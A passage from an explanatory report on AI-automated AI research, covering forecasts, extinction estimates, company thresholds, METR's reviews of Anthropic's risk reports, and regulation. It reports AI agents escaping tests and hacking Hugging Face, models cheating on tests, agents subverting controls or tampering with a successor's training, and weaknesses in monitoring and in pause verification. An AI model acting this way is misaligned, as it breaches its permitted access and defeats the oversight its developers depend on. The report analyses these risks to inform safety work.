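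The interview may also have raised the level of concern. Before participants said how worried they were, they discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a year, and then the idea of an intelligence explosion. The study defined the systems in question broadly, as any AI that contributes meaningfully to building the most advanced models, so two people who both called this a severe risk may have had very different systems in mind. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude classified participants' positions for the charts, including the one on risk.

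Many more people have since made a similar judgement in public. According to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". But the signers selected themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so their employees could sign it without disagreeing with their employer.

### Which milestones AI has reached

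Field and colleagues also asked what would show that automated research was close. This is perhaps the most useful part of the study, because others can check the predictions against what happened.

Field's follow-up lists several milestones that AI has since passed, but some of them are weak evidence. One is top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a participant had already cited during the interviews as something AI could do. Another is a system by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly changes training code, trains a model, and keeps or discards the change. This is closer to what people had in mind, although agents were already good at tasks where they can check whether each attempt worked.

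The more demanding milestones are harder to call:

| Milestone from the interviews | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A time horizon of 40 hours | METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in April, but could not measure reliably beyond that |
| Researchers become ten times as productive | The highest answers in Anthropic's informal polls reached 12 times, but METR gave the polls little weight |
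| AI invents a new kind of post-training that works on a large model | Anthropic tried one agent-invented method on a full-scale system and saw no clear gain |
| People can no longer follow a model's reasoning | OpenAI can rely less and less on what its models write as they work |
| Companies keep their best research models to themselves | An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic limited Fable 5's ability to do AI research |

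The participant who proposed the 40-hour milestone guessed that it was about five doublings away. At one doubling every four months, it would be reached in spring 2027. The April figure is consistent with that date.

The prediction about secrecy has been fairly accurate. Of the 20 people with a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and only four expected full public release. Some of the others thought companies would sell a weaker version and use the strongest one themselves, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Fable 5.

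### What forecasters expect from faster research

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on what people think automating AI research would lead to. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and ten "superforecasters", named for their very accurate predictions, mostly about world politics.

In the study, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a tripling of the earlier pace of progress. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

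Participants then gave new estimates assuming that AI had achieved certain results. When told to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%. A good test of this ability could therefore settle much of the disagreement about speed. The shadow evaluations are the closest to such a test so far, and agents did badly on them.

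Such a test would not settle the disagreement about consequences. METR asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the probability of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but remained far apart.

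Their written reasons partly explain this. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do most of what people can, and they expected enormous effects on the economy. The superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant this. They also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the worst outcomes. Someone could therefore accept every argument that AI research will speed up and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

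The study had only 18 participants, so a few different recruits could have changed these medians a lot. METR calls the results only suggestive and notes that answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The study also predates most of the evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR later estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace. That is still short of a threefold acceleration and uses a different measure, but it makes 8% look rather low.

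### Forecasts with dates

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives a 30% chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

Clark relies entirely on public evidence, much of it from benchmarks. One tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code. The best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Clark concludes that AI can already automate much, and perhaps all, of the engineering. The figure for 2027 is lower because research also seems to need some creativity, and in May 2026 Clark thought AI had not yet shown this in a major way.

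Clark thinks that if AI research and development isn't fully automated by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in current methods. That conclusion is too strong, because a chip shortage or a company's decision to keep people in charge could also delay full automation.

| Source | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A leading model can train its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
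| Pachocki, for OpenAI | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Jeff Clune, July 2026 | Self-improving AI | About 10% within two years, 50% within five |

Pachocki's date is a target rather than a forecast. A company may set an ambitious target to motivate staff or attract investors without thinking it will probably meet it. OpenAI also defined the "research intern" milestone that it later said it had reached. Meeting the March 2028 target wouldn't fulfil Clark's prediction, because people would still supervise the system.

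Clune is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and a founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that wants to build self-improving AI. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that the company has raised more than $650 million. Clune has at least as much reason as Clark to sound optimistic, yet he puts the chance of self-improvement by mid-2028 at only about 10%, while Clark's figures imply about 45%. They may mean different things by self-improvement.

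### How extinction can be a serious risk when current models are not

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that they do believe this. He personally estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

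Hubinger also judged that current models pose little risk. According to TMTPost's Chinese news report *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, his real worry is superintelligence from recursive self-improvement.

These two views are consistent because they are about different systems. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%, even if today's models add no risk. (These numbers are illustrative. Hubinger did not break his estimate down this way.) Evidence that current models behave well should lower the 40% only to the extent that the methods used on them would also work on far more capable systems, and Hubinger argues that nobody has shown this.

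Other well-known estimates cover different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters much milder than extinction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, said he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. His prediction doesn't cover how likely they are to do so.

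### Why sceptics are not convinced

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thinks Anthropic has inferred too much from how much code Claude writes. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, he says this shows that the technology is helpful, not that it is "a great leap". He expects AI to keep progressing, whether or not it speeds up. His objection to Anthropic's inference was a good criticism of the evidence the company published in June, but it is weaker against METR's November assessment of the models themselves.

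Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies are "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". He is mainly criticizing how companies talk, and they could be exaggerating something that is still partly true. Sayash Kapoor has more direct evidence for his doubts because he helped run the shadow evaluations.

Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, describes two technical limits in Schlak's article: people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and AI is not good enough at judging its own results. If it can't tell whether a change helped, self-improvement may stop after one round. Yang was about to start work at OpenAI, so he had little to gain from playing down the technology.

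Some of the researchers Field interviewed said that developers can reward a model for writing code that runs, but can't score research ideas the same way, because even very experienced scientists often can't tell in advance which ones will matter. This is a good reason to expect models' research judgement to improve more slowly than their coding, but it doesn't show that their judgement will stop improving.

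### Incentives on both sides

AI companies can profit when people believe their technology is about to become extremely powerful. Anthropic published its June warning about recursive self-improvement days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. Giansiracusa doubts that the company's accompanying call for the option to slow down was genuine.

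Self-interest doesn't easily explain all the warnings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he gave up money by leaving. The researchers in the interview study spoke anonymously, and those at AI companies still tended to see a clear path to automated research. Both facts suggest that these people believe what they say, though not that they are right.

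Researchers at AI companies can be sincere and still be a biased sample, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take jobs there and then work among people who agree. These researchers reply that they have watched AI improve from inside the companies and seen earlier objections fail. Either selection or experience could plausibly explain their views, and the interviews can't show which does.

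Employees with valuable shares have a financial reason to exaggerate how capable AI will become and to play down how dangerous it is. Coxon says that many senior staff express more fear in private than in public. If so, company statements may overstate the speed of progress and understate the risk.

Academics have incentives too. Interview participants said that universities reward criticism, and that someone there who talks about an intelligence explosion may look like a crank or even lose funding. Long experience of broken promises in AI can justify academics' doubts, but fear of ridicule can't. Academics also usually see new models later than the companies' staff do.

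### What a probability is worth without a track record

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a figure such as 10% suggests expertise nobody has. No one has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. People can check a weather forecaster's 10% forecasts by seeing whether it rains on about one in ten such days, but they can't check Hubinger's figure this way.

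Readers can tell from Hubinger's number that he does not consider extinction a remote possibility, which they could not tell from a phrase like "serious risk." But the number is not a measurement, and the difference between it and someone else's 5% or 20% means little.

Larger surveys help show how unusual such estimates are. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimates were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 0.08%, 1% and 2% if it is slow. Hubinger's estimate for extinction alone within a decade is higher than the panel's estimate for a much broader class of disasters by 2050.

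The panel has a poor record of forecasting AI progress, though. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the problems on a very hard coding test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although the test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five. In the spring, experts predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

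Some people who expect an intelligence explosion have predicted short-term AI progress well. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These were only the staff who agreed to be named, and their worst errors included expecting too much progress on tests of coding and AI research. Their results are still a reason to take their views on the next year or two seriously, but skill at predicting benchmark scores is much less relevant to whether people would lose control of a superintelligence.

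Clark's forecast is easier to score than Hubinger's, but it would take many such forecasts to show whose judgement to trust. A sceptic might give full automation by the end of 2028 a 20% chance, compared with Clark's 60%. Clark will have given the actual outcome three times the sceptic's probability if full automation happens by then, and half the sceptic's probability if it doesn't. Either result should shift opinion somewhat.

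## Company thresholds, outside reviews and laws

AI companies and governments have to choose safeguards before anyone knows whose forecasts are right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for taking extra precautions, based on how good AI becomes at AI research or how much it speeds that research up. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold. Its policy called for more security, monitoring and outside review, but did not require the company to slow down.

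### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did without it over at least three generations of models.
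- Automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more hardware together normally multiply a company's effective computing by nine each year, at twice the pace they would multiply it by 81. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace from doubling researchers' productivity.

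The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two, and ties them to the research organisation RAND's scale of protection against theft. Level 4 on that scale is meant to withstand most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

| Threshold | What AI must be able to do | What the company does then |
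|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all its researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursues ambitious security projects, monitors all critical AI development, assesses alignment and publishes reports for outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | Help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Meets a higher standard of security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Do research at a superhuman level, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Halts further development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
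| Google DeepMind, "acceleration" | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Aims for about level 3 security |
| Google DeepMind, "automation" | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Aims for about level 4 security |

A doubling of the pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level. Google DeepMind puts no number on "substantially", so it would have to decide for itself whether a doubling counts. It extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach these levels, which matters because research agents may do most of their work before any public release.

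Only OpenAI's "Critical" level halts development, and the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

In March 2025, Anthropic split its policy's threshold for AI research into two levels, according to its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). The lower level was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from misalignment and explain how it had dealt with them. The higher level was a dramatic acceleration, defined as two years of progress at the average 2018 to 2024 pace in a single year.

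On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version drops the entry-level threshold and has a separate one for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage their work. The change is sensible in one respect, because a model could do serious damage inside a company without being able to replace a junior researcher. But it also removed a threshold that Anthropic had just said it could barely rule out having crossed.

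The larger change was to what Anthropic promises. The old policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. For automated research, a developer that followed the recommendations would have to make a strong case that:

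- nobody is significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing them, even with the backing of a leading state;
- the same is true of malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive;
- its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

The recommendations also warn that by this stage AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and might be good at falsifying evidence. Developers should therefore consider whether their models have manipulated the key evidence. This is a much tougher standard than Anthropic's own plan, in which the company promises "systematic" alignment assessments but does not say what result would be good enough.

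Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is a fair argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but a weaker one against promising to prove that employees can't misuse the models, since that would take money and time but would not necessarily let a rival take the lead. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It has made further commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are following the same rules.

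A revision in April 2026 clarified that the doubling refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company is always free to do that, so the statement adds no commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it thinks its models are safe enough, and outsiders review some of these reports. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. METR found that the staff survey was weak, that Anthropic had neglected acceleration before full automation, and that it had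 counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. A lack of public reports is evidence only for models the public can use, because outsiders couldn't report on what a company's best research model had done if the company kept it to itself.

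The review had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report and published an updated review that anticipated the changes. METR had recommended a larger, better-designed survey and evidence that would show acceleration earlier. Anthropic's August report used such leading indicators, although it might have done so without METR's recommendation.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

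METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, because it put the factor below two when the private version implied 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so a precise threshold could not settle the question. The answer depended on who was judging and how cautious they wanted to be.

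METR's terms varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of a different section, relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review, METR saw far more and could disclose when an Anthropic redaction affected its findings.

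Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid helping rivals. That is a reasonable concern about publishing the evidence, but Anthropic could still show it to a second reviewer under the same secrecy.

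Anthropic has also given some power over reviews to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board and has no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request outside reviews, and the reviewers have needed its approval. This makes it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer, but it doesn't help if nobody requests a review.

### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

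The news that Anthropic had met its threshold came in documents for its sale of shares. Zinner compares three versions:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26, 2026 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2, 2026 | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10, 2026 | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

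The day before the last filing, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed. Cotra had already concluded from METR's redacted report that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, according to a quotation in Mowshowitz.

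Acting on expectations is right for an early warning, because a faster pace shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind them is finished. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In this case, the public seems to have learned sooner through securities law, which requires companies to warn investors about material risks, than through the safety policy.

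Anthropic had already put in place some of the measures that the threshold calls for. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished another on October 6, when it judged that an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against biological weapons did at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme.

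The measure most relevant to loss of control is what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for its models. This would directly address the danger that a research agent could tamper with its successor's training. But in August, Anthropic's monitoring covered only about half of what its internal agents processed. Using AI to monitor AI also creates a risk that both will make the same mistakes.

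None of these measures limits how fast Anthropic's research goes, even though the policy was supposed to prepare the company for a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic has begun to treat speed as a separate problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

### Minimum safeguards and better measurements

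Researchers had proposed simpler rules well before this. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer, Duan and colleagues recommended four safeguards for developers whose agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even once agents do much of this work.
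2. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.
3. They should quickly tell their government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research.
4. They should have security that prevents insiders and outsiders from stealing critical software, if rapid self-improvement to catastrophic abilities becomes possible.

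OpenAI's handling of its June alert showed that the second safeguard also needs a rule about who must act on a warning and how fast. The first safeguard is the most important and the vaguest. The paper could not specify how much understanding is enough, and agents' work may become harder to understand as it becomes more consequential.

Metrics could show whether a company's oversight is keeping up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which introduced the idea of an oversight gap, proposes that companies track, among other things, how they split their research spending, how researchers use their time, and how often AI systems try to subvert the controls on them.

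The share of a company's research spending that goes to computing can help show how far machines are replacing people, but only if the company reports the cost of running agents separately from the cost of experiments. If a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $8 billion on computing, computing accounts for 80% of the total. If the computing bill then rises to $38 billion and the staff bill stays the same, the share rises to 95%. That increase might mean that agents are doing more of the research, or only that the company is running larger experiments.

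How researchers spend their time is more informative about oversight. Suppose staff used to spend ten hours a week reviewing agents' work and now spend two, while the agents produce five times as much. Each piece of work gets a twenty-fifth of the human attention it used to. This would be fine if the agents had become much more reliable, so review time is most useful alongside a measure of how many errors get through.

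Counts of attempted subversion are the closest to a direct measure of the danger, but also the easiest to misread. If a company reports 20 attempts one quarter and 60 the next, its agents may have become less trustworthy, or its monitors may have improved. The company could estimate which happened by planting fake incidents and measuring the share its monitors catch. If they caught 20% of the planted incidents in the first quarter and 60% in the second, the true number of attempts was probably about 100 in both quarters.

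### What the laws require inside a company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on the most capable AI models. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessments of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

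The law doesn't require a company to get approval before using a model for its own research. A developer must publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to others, so it may not have to publish one for a model it uses only internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A researcher in the top tenth of AI users at OpenAI could use more than $1 million worth of AI in a year, at OpenAI's prices.

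SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls counts if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the agents were in a test, although that test was designed to measure hacking, not deception.

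New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, borrows heavily from the California law. It allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and creates a state office to oversee large developers. The shorter deadline would help people respond only to incidents that a company has recognised, and OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

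Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess throughout a model's life, including during development. But developers don't have to give regulators a full report on a model until they put it on the European market. A company could use a model for months to build its successor before that report was due.

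Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify three weaknesses that these American and European rules share. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal models. They tend to check compliance at fixed points, although an internal system can change continuously. And regulators know only what companies tell them. Checking at fixed points is an especially serious weakness for automated research. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew so fast between March and August 2026 that two quarterly summaries could have given almost completely different descriptions of the company.

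Chan and colleagues similarly find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report. The second problem would be fairly easy to fix, since several companies already track such indicators voluntarily.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

Europe may be the first place to test how far such rules apply inside a company. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after both disclosed that agents had got out of tests and hacked other systems. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover.

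Some lawyers argue that the AI Act did not cover the tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Read literally, the exemption covers much of what OpenAI was doing, because the model behind most of the attack was an internal research model.

There is a reasonable argument that the exemption doesn't apply, because it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and the agents attacked real companies. But the AI companies never meant to test their models on those targets, so a court might decide that the exception for real-world testing covers only planned trials, not accidents. Some of the agents also ran on models that were already on sale, to which the exemption applies less clearly.

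The preamble to the act says that obligations for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product. Building the next commercial model is arguably essential to providing a product, in which case the obligations would cover automated research. If the Commission or the courts disagreed, a company could automate all of its research and have very few obligations to European regulators until it released the resulting model.

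### Reporting and resident supervisors

Chan and colleagues propose that governments first find out what is happening inside the companies. Companies would report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, covering the following:

- what limits the pace of research, such as computing, data and the length of training runs;
- how much of the research AI does and how fast the models are improving;
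- how the company decides to give research agents wider use, how it oversees them and what incidents they cause.

The stricter requirements would apply only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or exceed some threshold of ability, so most small developers would be exempt.

Confidential reporting would also answer much of McCandlish's objection, because a regulator could see the evidence without rivals seeing it, although leaks would still be possible. Mowshowitz supports a quicker route suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper: having the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for its internal assessments and the unredacted METR report. That would reveal the state of only one company at one time and, unlike regular reports, would not show a trend.

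Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent parties evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them internally, or work inside the companies to audit or supervise research. They cite as precedents the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the agency that supervises national banks. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest example so far, but it lasted only eleven weeks. Anthropic could also refuse METR's requests, whereas an official supervisor could have a legal right to the information it asked for.

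Supervisors stationed at AI companies would lack the detailed, well-tested rules that nuclear inspectors can check a plant against. Anthropic concedes in its policy that one party's good risk assessment may look quite different from another's. Supervisors might also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, or hope to be hired by the company at much higher pay. Even so, they would make it much harder for a company to hide an incident, or to go weeks without realising how serious it was.

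### Limits on speed and a verified pause

Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to control the pace of AI research, since knowing that it is accelerating does not slow it down. One is to let companies continue only if they have adequate safeguards, such as reliable monitoring of their research agents. Another is to limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Governments could also require companies to run risky tests on networks with no outside connection, and prepare procedures for pausing particular research jobs in a data centre.

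A limit on capability would be hard to enforce with today's measurements. If a law had barred Anthropic from moving at more than twice its old pace, METR's estimate of 1.9 times would have suggested compliance, but the confidence interval was so wide that the company could have been well within the limit or far over it. A rule about safeguards is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a monitor is running and test whether it works.

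A government could also abuse such powers. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows every company except one it favours. That company and the government might then gain an enormous lead. An independent agency, published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. They would also slow the agency down, which is a real drawback if AI progress takes place over months.

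Delay does harm even when nobody abuses the power to impose it. An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies years or decades sooner, and people whom an earlier cure would have saved would die waiting for a later one. How much this matters depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with the time. A six-month pause to fix a known fault would forgo six months of benefits, while a pause with no condition for ending it could forgo far more. Justifying an open-ended pause therefore requires a much higher estimate of the danger.

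The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals would catch up, which was Anthropic's reason for weakening its commitments. This is a strong objection to one company or country stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that binds everyone. Anthropic itself says the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers. But each side would need good reason to believe the others had stopped, because a rival that kept going could gain a decisive advantage, possibly including a military one. Chan and colleagues warn that this prospect might even lead a country to threaten or attack a rival before the rival's lead became too great.

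Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that countries could eventually use security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and staff sources such as whistleblowers to check one another's compliance. These methods are largely independent, so a country trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But much of the hardware did not exist when they wrote, and nobody had tested it against a government determined to get around it.

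A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to build in secret, but a company could much more easily hide what the chips are doing. Agents doing forbidden AI research use hardware in much the same way as agents writing software for customers, so an inspector who could only count chips and measure their electricity use would struggle to tell them apart. The company could also spread small experiments over many sites.

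Better algorithms would make a secret training run easier to hide every year, because it would need fewer chips. Lermen estimates that they halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. If that continues, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 12,500 in two years. A verified pause could slow this by covering research on algorithms as well as large training runs, but that research needs far less hardware and would be the hardest part to monitor. An agreement would therefore be easiest to verify if countries made it while building a dangerous system still took a very large data centre.

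## How tractable each concern is

Misbehaviour by current models is more tractable than loss of control through automated research, because extra work is likely to reduce more of it in the time available. Loss of control would be far more serious, so someone deciding what to work on has to consider both tractability and seriousness.

Suppose current misbehaviour will do 10 units of harm, and $100 million of research would prevent half of it. Suppose also that the expected harm from loss of control is 1,000 units, and the same money would prevent 1% of it. Spending the money on current models would prevent 5 units of harm and spending it on loss of control would prevent 10, so the less tractable problem would be the better one to fund. If the money would prevent only 0.1% of the harm from loss of control, or 1 unit, current models would be the better choice. Researchers can check the 50% figure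 by experiment, but 1% and 0.1% would both be guesses, so people who agree about how bad a loss of control would be can still disagree about what to do first.

### Five tests

| | Misbehaviour by current models | Loss of control through automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Can people observe it now? | Yes, in tests and real incidents | Only early signs, such as faster progress and less human review |
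| Can they try a fix and measure the result? | Yes, often within months | Only for parts of the problem |
| Can they undo a failure? | They can retrain or withdraw the model, but not always repair the damage | Perhaps not |
| How much time do they have? | The harm has begun, but there is no deadline | Unknown, and safeguards have to be ready beforehand |
| Who can act? | Each developer on its own | Several developers and governments together |

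OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows how fast a developer can work on misbehaviour it has seen. The company discovered on July 20 that its agents were responsible. It then built a test with a similar opportunity to cheat, and on September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra, which never cheated on that test.

Nobody can recreate a loss of control incident, because none has happened, and a fully realistic test would need a system that people could not correct. But people can test some of the steps that might lead to loss of control. A company can hide errors in its agents' work and count how many the reviewers catch, or check whether a fault in one model turns up in the next. These problems are about as tractable as current misbehaviour. It is much harder to find out in advance whether the same safeguards would work on a far more capable system.

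There is also less time to prepare than it seems. In December 2026, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher was 15 months away. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so governments would need to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence came in.

A developer can retrain its own model or pause its own research without anyone's agreement, but Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer would mostly change which company was in the lead. Even people who worry about automated research disagree about the remedy. Nearly all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured making companies more transparent, but they were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Some thought certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

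### How far training reduces misbehaviour

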